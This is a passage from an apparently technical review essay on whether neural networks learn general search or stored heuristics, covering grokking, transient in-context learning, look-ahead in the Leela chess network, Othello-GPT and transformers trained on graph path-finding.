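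Near the critical training-set size, some networks learned a mixture of the memorised and general solutions. Of 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training sums, at least six ended with middling accuracy on unseen sums (83% in one example). This result was consistent with the theory but did not follow from it.

The account is incomplete because grokking also happens without weight decay. Power and colleagues used none in their division run, although the networks of Nanda and colleagues did not grok without some form of regularisation, meaning extra pressure towards simpler solutions. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself exerts a weaker pressure of this kind. Delayed generalisation alone also does not show that one circuit has replaced another. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found the delay in linear regression and other models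 that are not neural networks. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic data. They trace the delay to a difference in how training loss and test loss depend on the size of the weights.

The results on addition support the idea that training can replace a solution that already fits the training data. The comparison between solutions has the same form as the handover condition, but uses squared weights instead of bits. A search circuit with a short description might therefore not displace other solutions, because it would have to produce strong scores from small weights. Training would also need a gradual path to the circuit. Such a path is easier to find for addition than for route-finding, because even one frequency gives useful evidence about the answer.

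### A list of known rules

The regression networks that learned to take gradient steps were trained on a new rule in every sequence, so they had no memorised solution to displace. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) instead trained transformers on a fixed list of rules, where a rule was a set of eight weights. Each training sequence used one rule from the list, with fresh inputs and noise, and contained up to 16 examples.

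A network can predict these sequences in two ways. It can store the list of training rules and weight each rule by how well it fits the examples so far. If rule i has a total squared error of E_i on those examples and the noise has variance σ², its weight is proportional to exp(−E_i / (2σ²)). The network can also fit a rule directly to the examples by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. Using the stored list gives the lowest possible loss on the training rules, while ridge regression gives the lowest possible loss on new rules drawn from the same source.

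Suppose each rule has only one weight, a slope, and the list contains slopes 1 and 4. The noise variance is 0.25, as in the experiment, and the points happen to lie exactly on the line.

| True slope | Points seen | Estimate from the stored list | Estimate from ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (on the list) | (1, 1) | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 2 (new) | (1, 2) | 1.01 | 1.60 |
| 2 (new) | (1, 2) four times | 1.00 | 1.88 |

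A model that relies on a stored list of slopes predicts correctly after one example point if the slope is on the list. If the slope is new, the model settles on the nearest one on its list, and further examples only reinforce the error.

With up to about 64 rules in training, the transformers behaved like the stored list and did badly on new rules. With more rules, they moved towards ridge regression. The main result is that training on more sequences without adding rules made the network rely more on the list below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 rules, and made it more like ridge regression above that threshold.

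That is surprising because the stored list still had a slightly lower training loss, so better predictions on the training rules cannot explain why the network used the general method. The network was also not using a blurred version of the list, because it outperformed the best such version on new rules. Weight decay lowered the threshold, while making a small network wider or deeper raised it. Both effects fit the view that a long list is hard to store.

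But a network above the threshold came closer to ridge regression throughout training, rather than learning the list first and then discarding it. Replacement happened below the threshold, where a network first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it towards the list. This is the reverse of grokking, in which a network memorises first and generalises later. For lists of up to about 1,000 rules, quadrupling the number of rules roughly doubled the time before the network turned towards the list.

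"Memorised" and "general" also don't correspond neatly to "heuristic" and "search" here. Taken literally, the memorising method looks more like a search, because it scores thousands of candidate rules from a stored list against the data, while ridge regression calculates one answer. Raventós and colleagues compared the networks' predictions with those of the two methods but did not examine how the networks produced them, so the networks may use a shortcut for either method.

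### In-context learning that fades

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, found a similar drift in networks that label images. Each input contained eight handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a ninth character to label. The characters came from 1,600 classes, and each class kept its label throughout training. Three of the eight examples belonged to the same class as the ninth. The network could therefore either copy the label from those examples (in-context learning) or recall it from its weights.

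The researchers tested the two strategies separately. In one test, they gave two classes new labels at random, so only copying could work. In the other, they left the ninth character's class out of the examples, so only recall could work. Over training, the ability to copy appeared, peaked and faded, while recall slowly improved. The training loss fell throughout, so a developer who watched only the loss would have missed the change. An earlier study with the same design had stopped after 500,000 steps, before copying peaked, whereas Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million.

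Copying should have been enough, since every training input contained the right label. Singh and colleagues suggest that attention never matches two different drawings of a character perfectly, which leaves copying with a slightly higher loss than recall. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) supports this with the finding that in-context learning persisted when the examples included the exact image that the network had to label. The paper also proposes a small mathematical model in which the strategies both cooperate and compete during training, so their relation may be more complicated than one circuit displacing another.

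Adding more classes slowed the fading, as did using wider networks, which have more room for both strategies. Deeper networks did not consistently help. A moderately skewed distribution, in which some classes are common and many are rare, delayed the peak and made the decline more gradual. With a very strong skew, the network never learned to copy.

The most effective change was a penalty on squared weights. At the right strength, it preserved in-context learning throughout training, and recall faded instead. Applying the penalty only to the MLP layers, where earlier work had located stored information, also reduced the fading of in-context learning, but applying it only to attention did not. Varma and colleagues suspect that efficiency explains this too, since copying from the context works for any label and so doesn't become less efficient when there are more classes.

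### Predicting the switch

In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) try to predict when a network will switch between memorising and generalising. They trained transformers on three kinds of task: regression, labelling items, and estimating the mix of balls in an urn after seeing some of them. They compared each network with a memorising predictor based on the training tasks themselves and a generalising predictor based only on the distribution those tasks came from.

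Their model treats the network's output as a weighted average of the two predictors. Each predictor's weight depends on how well it has predicted the training data and how complex it is. Early in training, the simpler, general predictor dominates because there is little evidence to justify a complex one. As training continues, the memorising predictor's lower loss counts for more, until it outweighs the extra complexity.

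Suppose there are D tasks, and memorising them adds 10D to the complexity. Suppose also that knowing the tasks lowers the loss by 20/D per training sequence, because knowing a long list helps less than knowing a short one. After N sequences, the memorising predictor wins if

20N/D > 10D

which means N > D²/2. With 10 tasks, the switch comes after 50 sequences. With 20 it comes after 200, and with 40 after 800.

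The real model is more complicated, since it assumes that loss falls as a power of the amount of training data. Wurgaft and colleagues did find that the time to the switch grew faster than in proportion to the number of tasks. This raises a doubt about the threshold in the regression experiment, because if a longer list mainly postpones the switch, some networks above the threshold might return to the list after much more training. Raventós and colleagues trained a small network for four times as long and found the same threshold, but they acknowledge that any experiment can only train for a finite time.

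With only three free parameters, the model predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly, including under conditions that were not used to fit it. Its predictions do not use the networks' weights, so it cannot establish whether a network contains two separate mechanisms or a single one that behaves like a mixture.

### Replacement in both directions

| Experiment | Dominant at first | Takes over later | Likely reason |
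|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition with enough data | Memorised sums | Trigonometric circuit | The circuit needs smaller weights |
| Further training on a small subset of the sums | Trigonometric circuit | Memorised sums | A few sums are cheap to memorise |
| Regression with a list below the threshold | Fitting by ridge regression | Stored list of rules | The list predicts known rules better |
| Labelling images without weight decay | Copying labels from the context | Labels stored in the weights | Copying depends on an inexact match |

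Which solution displaces the other depends on their efficiency and their fit to the training data, not only on their generality. In modular addition, both solutions fit the training data almost perfectly, so the more efficient one lasts. In the regression and labelling experiments, the memorised solution fits slightly better, and with enough training this advantage can outweigh its inefficiency. A network that had learned to search could therefore return to memorised rules if they predicted its training data slightly better, especially if the same cases kept coming up.

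A network can also use both kinds of solution. Singh and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which a network trained on a skewed distribution recalled the labels of common classes and used the context to label rare ones. Under the handover condition, by contrast, a search developed for difficult cases would later take over the easy ones too. If language modelling resembles this labelling task, a language model might keep stored answers for frequent situations and use a general procedure only for unusual ones.

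### Grokking and the training of language models

Lawrence Chan, one of the researchers on the modular addition study, was the commenter who doubted that grokking is the mechanism for displacement in language models. One difference between the two kinds of training is repetition. Nanda and colleagues' network trained on the same 3,800 sums about 10,000 times before it generalised, whereas much of a language model's training text appears only a few times.

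Nanda made a similar criticism of his own work in a later comment on his post with Lieberum, where he described grokking as "a fragile and transitionary state" that needs just the right settings. The network only memorises if it has slightly less data, and generalises immediately if it has slightly more. He expects that what people call reasoning in a language model is a mixture of many circuits, each perhaps with its own transition, so the whole model is unlikely to change suddenly.

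Varma and colleagues add that their explanation relies on there being no circuits intermediate between the memorising and the general ones. Language modelling draws on spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, and the circuits for these probably vary widely in efficiency and in how quickly a model learns them. Efficiency is also harder to define, because no circuit predicts all the training text perfectly.

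*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) looks for grokking during pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. It studies OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token. It measures memorisation by the loss on samples of the pretraining text, and generalisation by performance on tests of mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge. It focuses on samples that the model learns to predict correctly before training ends, and examines when generalisation appears and how long it lasts. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) cites Li and colleagues for the finding that generalisation in mixture-of-experts language models tends to follow memorisation.

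That order is compatible with displacement, but we would also expect it if the model built on what it had memorised. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* tries to exploit this second possibility by first making a language model memorise data by rote and then fine-tuning it to generalise from them. To show displacement in pretraining, researchers would need something like excluded loss for a language model, so that they could remove the general mechanism and check whether the model still gives the memorised answers.

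## Chess networks trained to imitate search

Predicting ordinary text seldom requires planning, but predicting the moves of a chess program that searches might often require it. The program finds its move by trying continuations, while a network trained to imitate it has to predict that move from the position alone, in one forward pass. The network could use stored patterns or run its own search. Memorising whole positions would not help much, because new games soon reach positions absent from training. Chess is also easier for researchers to study than text in one respect, because a strong engine can work out the best line of play, so they know which future moves to look for in the network's activations.

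### Predicting the results of tree search

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a chess engine that combines a neural network with tree search. The network outputs a policy, which gives each legal move a probability, and a value, which estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The search visits a move more often if the policy favours it or if the positions after it have good values (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, 2025). The engine then plays the move with the most visits. Developers train the policy by cross-entropy to match each move's share of the visits, and the value to match the result of the game.

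Suppose a search makes 800 visits: 600 to a knight move, 150 to a queen move and 50 to a rook move. The targets for the policy are 0.75, 0.1875 and 0.0625. The search ran a network on hundreds of positions to produce these numbers, and the policy has to predict them from a single run on the position where the search began.

Most studies of Leela use a version called T82. Its developers trained it on search results from an earlier model, so it is a predictor in the same sense as a language model. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) similarly describes the newer BT4 network as one that "only imitates the recorded search statistics".

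Leela's training differs from predicting human text. In the directions around the ring of towns, a good predictor had to reproduce people's detours. Leela's targets come from a procedure designed to win, so predicting them well is nearly the same task as choosing good moves. Its input also contains the whole board, whereas a text predictor's input omits much of what the writer knew. These differences make chess a favourable case for learned search. If search failed to form here, that would be strong evidence against finding it in a language model, but its presence here would be only weak evidence in favour.

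### Puzzles that a weaker network cannot solve

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied T82's policy without the external search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. Each of its 64 token positions corresponds to a square of the board, and every position can attend to every other. The final score of a move depends only on the activations at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. The researchers guessed that the network might also store information about future moves at the squares those moves involve.

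Many chess positions need no look-ahead, so Jenner and colleagues selected ones that probably do. They started with 900,000 puzzles from the website Lichess, each with one winning move and a known best line for both players. They count every turn by either player as a move, so the third move is the solver's second. A puzzle stayed in the set only if it met these conditions:

- Leela gave each of the solver's moves a probability of at least 50%.
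- A much smaller network, with 390,000 parameters, gave each of them at most 10%.
- The smaller network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that there was one obvious reply.

This left about 22,500 puzzles, many of them sacrifices. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the solver's first move in 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% of the original puzzles.

### A knight sacrifice on g6

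In one puzzle, White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to capture it with the h-file pawn. White's rook then gives checkmate by moving from d4 to h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should influence its choice of the knight move.

Jenner and colleagues tested this with activation patching, which needs a second position that differs slightly from the first. Their program tried hundreds of small changes, such as adding a pawn or moving a piece. It kept those that made Leela's probability for the winning move fall below 10%, then chose the one that affected the smaller network least. Simple heuristics should mostly miss such a change. In this puzzle, the change was on h6. The researchers then copied activations from the altered position into a run on the original, one square and one layer at a time.

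In early layers, patching h6 had the largest effect, as expected, since the two inputs differ only there. In middle layers h4 became important, and in late layers g6 did, because the network reads the score of the knight move from that square. The same sequence appeared across the dataset. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct move, ln(p / (1 − p)), by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most important of the 61 remaining squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

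Head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger effect than any other attention head. It often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's, here from h4 to g6. Setting the single weight connecting the two landing squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect. Since the single weight has such a large effect in only a minority of puzzles, it can be only part of the mechanism.

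Other heads attend along the moves of one kind of piece. The researchers counted 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. Rook heads could help the network work out what a rook on h4 would attack. The researchers tested this idea on puzzles with longer lines. They stopped the heads for the piece making the third move from carrying information out of that move's landing square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

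Finally, a probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy after layer 12, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of Leela. The probe was given the first move's target square, and every puzzle had a single clear line that Leela had already solved, so the probe's accuracy would probably be lower on ordinary positions.

The effects were generally weaker in puzzles where the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move. In those puzzles, the single weight in L12H12 mattered less than the other 4,095 combined. In Filan's interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (2024), Jenner said that some puzzles showed almost no effect even after the filtering. He also said that removing what the probe had found often harmed performance, but random changes to the activations could do as much damage. The main evidence for look-ahead therefore comes from the patching and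 the attention heads.

Jenner and colleagues tested whether Leela looks ahead along one line of play, but not whether it compares several. They used unusually complex positions, and they do not claim to know what algorithm Leela uses.

### Look-ahead or a pattern several moves long

One critic argued that all this evidence also fits a network that has learned multi-move patterns. Such a pattern might combine a knight that can reach g6, a pawn that has to capture it and a rook that can reach the open file. The pattern includes h4, so damaging the information on h4 would break it, even if the network never worked out the position after the capture.

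The critic tested Leela on 1,895 composed chess problems, which tend to look unlike positions from real games. Each had only one winning first move, and Leela found it in slightly more than half of them. In the mating problems Leela solved, its value output gave White only about a 40% chance of winning, against about 30% in those it missed. A player who had found a forced mate would be nearly certain of winning. Leela also found the first move more often when the mate was further away.

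One of the Leela researchers replied that these problems were probably so hard that the network often found the right first move without finding the reason for it. The filter with the smaller network was meant to exclude such lucky guesses. He agreed that look-ahead might account for only a small part of Leela's strength and expected most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns.

The look-ahead and stored-pattern explanations differ mainly in how widely the network reuses its machinery. A network relying on stored patterns would have a separate one for each arrangement of pieces, like entries in a table. But attention head L12H12 carries information between whichever squares the line of moves uses, and the rook heads work all over the board. This reuse favours look-ahead, at least in the puzzles where those heads matter.

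### Longer lines and alternative lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests on T82 to the fifth and seventh moves. Patching the fifth move's landing square affected the first move in most groups of puzzles. A probe for the seventh move's square had low accuracy, though better than on an untrained network, which suggests that seven moves is near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

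L12H12 also seemed to carry information back from the fifth move, but only when the moves used certain arrangements of squares. It mattered more in lines that ended in checkmate, while another head in the same layer mattered more in other lines. A general look-ahead procedure would explain why the head works at different distances, and a collection of patterns would explain why it depends on the arrangement of squares. Cruz accepts that the results cannot show whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

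Cruz also examined 609 puzzles in which Leela divided its probability about equally between two first moves, each with its own continuation. Patching the square of the third move in one continuation often raised the probability of the other first move. This suggests that Leela's score for a first move depends on the moves that follow it.

However, this effect requires little comparison between moves, because the probabilities have to add up to 1. If two moves each have a raw score of 2 and no other move has a realistic chance, each gets 50%. Lowering one score to 1 raises the other move's probability to 73%, even if the network calculated the two scores separately.

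The network's calculations for different moves seem to be largely separate. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke BT4's computation down into features, many of which correspond to something recognisable, such as a square where the queen could give mate. For each of the two most likely moves in a position, they took the 100 features with the most influence. On average, only 7% of the features in the two sets combined were in both. In positions where the network clearly preferred one move, disabling a feature changed later features for the same move by an average of 67%, but those for the other move by only 1.8%.

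Jenner told Filan about a more direct test of whether the network compares lines. In positions with two ways to start a mating attack, disrupting either one alone left Leela's value high, but disrupting both lowered it by more than the two separate effects combined. The value would behave this way if the network took the better of the two lines. However, the researchers tried the test on only a few positions and never published it.

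### Mates that the network finds and then drops

Sandmann and colleagues examined how T82's preferred move changes from layer to layer. They calculated what the policy would be if the remaining layers added nothing, and had these intermediate policies play one another. Their rating rose from 351 at the input to 993 after layer 5, but only to 1,117 after layer 11. It then rose to 2,268 over the last three layers.

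In one mate-in-two puzzle, the policy read out at the input favoured queen moves, and those at the early layers favoured captures. The top-ranked move was a check by layer 9, a quiet rook move at layer 12, and the correct knight sacrifice at the end. Across many positions, the ranking of moves in the early and middle layers was almost uncorrelated with the final ranking. The network does not appear to start with a few good candidates and gradually narrow them down, although it may be collecting information that these intermediate policies do not reflect.

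Sometimes an intermediate layer favours the winning move but the final output does not. Sandmann and colleagues used a filter like Jenner and colleagues' to collect 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles". Nearly half end in checkmate, and in about half of those the solver mates in two moves. In 68% of the forgotten puzzles, the network played a quiet move instead of the winning one.

Chance seems unlikely to explain all the forgotten puzzles, although an intermediate layer might sometimes find the right move that way because the favourite changes so often. In 63% of these puzzles, the right move was still the favourite after the last attention step, and only the final MLP displaced it. The look-ahead machinery also worked much as it did in solved puzzles: a probe found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles, and L12H12 again carried information back to the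 first move.

Sandmann and colleagues attribute the change to a learned preference for safe play, which grows in the late layers. When they altered activations near the end of the network to reduce the weight on the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the intervention raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, although Leela failed 129 that it had solved before. Leela also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved. The intervention must therefore do more than uncover moves the network had already found, which makes the explanation less certain.

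When the researchers ran Leela's own training search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move 93% of its visits on average, so the training objective does not seem to cause the forgetting. Positions like these were probably too rare in training to correct a preference that usually helps.

The value output gives stronger evidence against a full search. In 97% of forgotten puzzles, it rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move Leela chose. Each rating takes a separate forward pass. If the policy reliably made the same comparison within a single pass, it would have chosen the correct move in nearly all of these puzzles.

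Lin and colleagues found a similar failure in BT4, in a position where White's queen can give mate at once. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture. When they disabled a feature that registers White's pawn on g2, the probability of the queen move rose to 90.6%. That pawn seems irrelevant to the mate, and a search that tried the queen move would find that it ends the game.

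The forgotten puzzles are evidence against the argument that search displaces heuristics. In these puzzles, look-ahead contributes to the right answer, but a heuristic in a later layer overrides it. However, these studies examined finished networks, so they can't show whether look-ahead replaced any heuristics earlier in training.

### Learning Stockfish's evaluations

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Anian Ruoss and colleagues tested how strongly a network could play by imitating Stockfish, an engine that relies heavily on search. They used Stockfish 16 to annotate 10 million games, producing 15 billion data points, and trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's evaluations, including the value of each legal move. The largest models predicted these values quite accurately on new boards.

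Without explicit search, the resulting player reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess, which the researchers describe as grandmaster level. It was still weaker than Stockfish, and they conclude that perfect imitation is not yet possible. One likely reason is that the transformer has a fixed number of layers, while Stockfish can examine more continuations when a position is difficult.

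This rating is difficult to compare with Leela's. Jenner and colleagues report a rating above 2600 for a bot that used only the policy of a slightly smaller Leela network. Sandmann and colleagues' bot, which used T82 but chose its opening moves partly at random, reached only 2099 in blitz. On tactical puzzles, T82 and the Stockfish imitator seem about equally strong.

A network's playing strength also does not show how it evaluates moves. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the Stockfish imitator may have learned to look ahead, because it resembles Leela in architecture and strength, but this remains a conjecture. If a program plays whichever legal move the network scores highest, the program compares the moves and the network only has to estimate the value of each one. It could do that with look-ahead, stored patterns or both.

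### Local rules in an Othello network

Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer trained on the board game Othello, provides clearer evidence for stored rules. In Othello, a player places a disc to trap a straight row of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The network receives the moves played so far and predicts which next moves are legal. To do this well, it has to keep track of the board.

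Researchers who reverse-engineered Othello-GPT found many independent rules, each concerned with a small part of the board. They did not find a single procedure that could update the whole board by following each direction from the new disc and flipping the trapped discs. They could not rule out such a procedure operating alongside the rules, but their best guess was that the network had learned only a collection of heuristics.

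If training strongly favoured short descriptions, we would expect the network to learn the single procedure. The input format may explain why Othello-GPT did not. Its tokens are moves, so applying the same weights at every token does not automatically apply the same rule at every square. One commenter pointed out that repeating a set of general rules wherever they are needed may take as many weights as storing the full conditions for each square. In Leela, the tokens are squares, so a head that follows rook moves works across the whole board without extra weights. The two networks may therefore differ as much because of their inputs as because of their games.

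The Othello result also says little about look-ahead, since whether a move is legal depends only on the current board.

### One line or a search over several

There is strong evidence that Leela looks ahead in some tactical positions. The network contains information about a later move, this information affects its choice of first move, and particular attention heads carry it between the relevant squares. Leela could do all of this by considering only one line of play.

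Cruz's results and those of Lin and colleagues suggest that Leela scores several first moves in parallel, based partly on what could follow them. It gives the highest probability to the move with the highest score. On a generous reading, that meets the 2019 definition of a mesa-optimiser. But the programmers built much of this search into the network. Its output has a place for every possible move, and the last step turns the scores into probabilities, so raising one move's score lowers the probabilities of the others. The part that training clearly added is a way of scoring moves that takes later moves into account.

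A full chess search would also have to compare the opponent's replies, because a move is only as good as its result against the best defence. Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles with one obvious reply, and patching the reply's square had little effect when that square differed from the first move's. Cruz found signs that the network represents the opponent's moves, but no clear direct effect of those representations on the move it chooses. None of these studies shows that Leela compares several defences, and the forgotten mates suggest that it does not check even short lines reliably.

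The studies also leave open whether Leela's look-ahead could work towards a different goal. The critic who proposed multi-move patterns suggested training the network further on helpmates, puzzles in which both players cooperate to reach checkmate. A general search would need little more than a new criterion for the opponent's moves, while many patterns from competitive play would become useless. One of the Leela researchers expected the network to learn helpmates faster than an untrained one would, but mostly through something closer to pattern recognition than search.

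## Transformers trained to find paths in graphs

Leela's training positions came from whole games, so nobody controlled how many of them required look-ahead. Researchers can control this with path-finding problems. A graph is a set of points, called vertices or nodes, joined by edges, like the towns and roads on the ring. A program can generate millions of graphs, label their nodes at random so that memorising a map doesn't help, and set how many steps ahead the network must look.

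### Climbing a tree from the goal

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million parameters on binary trees of 16 nodes. The input listed the edges in random order, then gave the goal (a leaf) and the root. The network had to predict the path from the root to the goal, one node at a time. After training on 150,000 trees, it got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

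At a fork, nothing nearby shows which branch contains the goal. But each node has only one parent, so the path up from the goal is unambiguous. The network works upward along this path, a procedure the researchers call backward chaining. Suppose the edges are R→A, R→B, A→C, B→D and D→G, with root R and goal G. The first layer copies the upper node of each edge to the position of the lower one, so the position for G also holds D. It also copies G to the position where the network makes its prediction. There, the second layer finds the edge that ends in G and fetches D. The third layer fetches B and the fourth fetches R. B is the node just below the root, so the network predicts B. With six layers, it can climb at most five edges this way.

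Brinkmann and colleagues tested this with a strict form of activation patching. If the third layer's attention only supplies the node two edges above the goal, swapping its output between any two trees that share that node should make no difference. They made such swaps throughout the network, which kept almost all of its performance on paths of up to five edges.

For longer paths, the network also climbs from several other nodes at once, using positions whose own tokens are no longer needed, such as commas. It then joins the partial paths. Replacing the activations at these positions had little or no effect on paths of up to five edges but a large effect on longer ones. The last two layers also favour children of the current node that have children of their own. This heuristic often helps when the goal is far away, because a dead end cannot lead to it.

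So the network looks ahead, uses what it finds and accepts a new goal in every input. It compares few alternatives, though, because each step up a tree has only one possible result. The network also keeps a heuristic for cases its algorithm can't fully handle. Even so, its algorithm is much tidier than *Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicted.

### How far a few layers can reach

Tracing a path back from the goal is harder in a graph where a node can have several parents. Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small transformers on such graphs, which had one-way edges and no cycles. Given a start and a goal, the network had to predict the next node on a path between them.

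They found that their successful networks used path merging. Each vertex's position stores the set of vertices found so far to be reachable from it. In each layer, attention finds a vertex at the edge of this set and adds that vertex's own set. All positions do this in parallel.

In a path with vertices numbered from 0 to 16, each vertex at first stores only the next one. In the first layer, vertex 0 adds what vertex 1 stores and so reaches vertex 2, while vertex 2 reaches vertex 4. In the second layer, vertex 0 adds what vertex 2 stores and reaches vertex 4. It reaches vertex 8 in the third layer and vertex 16 in the fourth. Merging therefore covers a 16-step path in four layers, whereas a network that adds one step per layer needs sixteen.

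| Layers used | Reach when each layer adds a step | Reach when each layer doubles it | Reach when each layer triples it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 27 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 81 |

The last column comes from *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a mathematical analysis of a simplified transformer that determines which vertices are connected. If each vertex stores the set of vertices within r steps of it, the sets of two vertices up to 2r steps apart share a vertex, and attention can match them on it. Copying the other vertex's set then adds up to r more steps, extending the reach to 3r. Ye and colleagues prove that L layers can handle every graph in which connected vertices are at most 3^L steps apart. They also prove that, if no weight is negative, L layers cannot handle every graph in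 which two vertices are 3^L + 1 steps apart.

These results weaken two objections to learned search in transformers. A fixed number of layers limits the length of a route, but *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) cites theoretical work showing that the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the graph's size. The objection about separate copies of a loop is also much weaker. In the invented example with 400 bits per round, eight rounds become three, so the copies take 1,200 bits instead of 3,200, which is close to the point where replacing the stored rules would save bits. Using fewer layers takes more memory, because every vertex needs its own set.

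To find the algorithm, Saparov and colleagues altered attention weights and input vertices one at a time for 2,000 inputs and recorded which changes mattered. Path merging accounted for almost all of the trained networks' examples, but not for an untrained network's. The networks did not always merge the largest sets available. A network trained on up to 12 steps of look-ahead could also handle 13 and 14 but no more, perhaps because its six layers were more than it needed for 12.

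Path merging is closer to the 2019 definition than backward chaining on a tree is. If the network represents which nodes are reachable from each neighbour of the start, it can choose the neighbour whose set contains the goal. However, the analysis mainly traced the correct path, so it provides less evidence about how the network rejects the others. The network also checks only whether the goal is reachable, so it would need another criterion to select a shorter or faster route.

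### Data that make shortcuts fail

The networks learned path merging only from suitable data. Saparov and colleagues measure difficulty by look-ahead, the number of steps a network must follow before it can tell the right branch from the wrong ones. If every wrong branch ends after two steps, for example, two steps are enough. They compared three sources of training graphs, each with up to 41 vertices:

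- Random graphs usually needed only one or two steps, and harder cases became exponentially rarer. The network trained on them did badly on longer look-aheads, including lengths that it had seen in training.
- Star-shaped graphs had several arms of equal length, with the start in the centre and the goal at the end of an arm. The number and length of the arms varied. Training on these gave reasonable results on the balanced graphs described next, but worse ones on random graphs.
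- Balanced graphs included every length of look-ahead equally often, and the researchers designed them so that simple heuristics would not work. The network trained on them was nearly perfect on all three kinds of graph.

The result with balanced training data shows that gradient descent can find a general path-finding procedure. It also shows that this may take a lot of help, since ordinary text contains many easy cases and useful shortcuts.

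Ye and colleagues found a different way that training data can lead to a shortcut. They trained two-layer transformers on random graphs with 20 vertices, and the networks were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind. But they hardly ever got the whole answer right on graphs made of two separate chains of ten vertices, even though two layers can in theory handle the longest distance in these graphs, which is nine steps. The networks had apparently learned to guess that vertices with many edges are connected, which is usually true in random graphs.

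The analysis of the simplified transformer explains why. If two connected vertices are too far apart for path merging, the algorithm wrongly treats them as unconnected, and counting edges is the only other way to lower the loss. Training on many such pairs strengthens the edge-counting shortcut, while training on pairs close enough for path merging strengthens the algorithm. When Ye and colleagues removed the graphs with pairs that were too far apart, both simplified and standard transformers learned the algorithm.

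This complicates the argument that difficult, varied data favour search. More difficult data favour search only up to the limit of what the network can compute, and beyond that limit they can favour heuristics.

Ye and colleagues also observed something like displacement. In a one-layer network trained on eight-vertex graphs, the algorithm and the edge-counting shortcut both took up a growing share of the weights at first, but later the shortcut's share shrank while the algorithm's kept growing. This supports the version of the displacement argument based on generality, not the one based on short descriptions, because the algorithm predicts better on the graphs it can handle.

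### Larger graphs and larger networks

Even with balanced data, learning became unreliable as graphs grew. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks from 14 random starting points for each maximum graph size. Fewer runs reached 99.5% accuracy in training as that size increased, until hardly any did. Rewriting the edges as sentences such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus" gave much the same pattern.

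Larger networks did not solve the problem. On graphs of up to 31 vertices, they reached an early plateau sooner, but network size had no clear relation to how much training was needed to get past it. Large graphs remained difficult even when the network could write out its search. Saparov and colleagues conclude that scale alone is unlikely to produce robust search, though they say that much larger models, or training that starts with easy cases, might do better. I give more weight to starting with easy cases, because the experiments on star-shaped graphs support it.

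### A shortcut through the correct answer

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a task that looks almost trivial. It uses a graph they call a path-star, in which several arms of equal length lead out from a central node and the goal is at the end of one arm. The network receives the centre, the goal and a randomly ordered list of edges, and has to write the path from the centre to the goal. Only the first step requires a choice, because each node between the centre and the goal has only one edge leading outwards.

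Under teacher forcing, the network is given the correct earlier nodes, so it can predict the third node without any information about the goal, by looking up the edge that begins with the second node and copying the node at its other end. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from people around it.

Suppose there are five arms, each with four nodes after the centre, and 100 possible labels. A network that spreads its probability evenly over the labels has a loss of ln 100 ≈ 4.6 per node, or 18.4 for the path. Once it has learned the shortcut and guesses evenly among the five first nodes, its loss for the path is ln 5 ≈ 1.6, about 91% lower, but it still cannot identify which arm leads to the goal.

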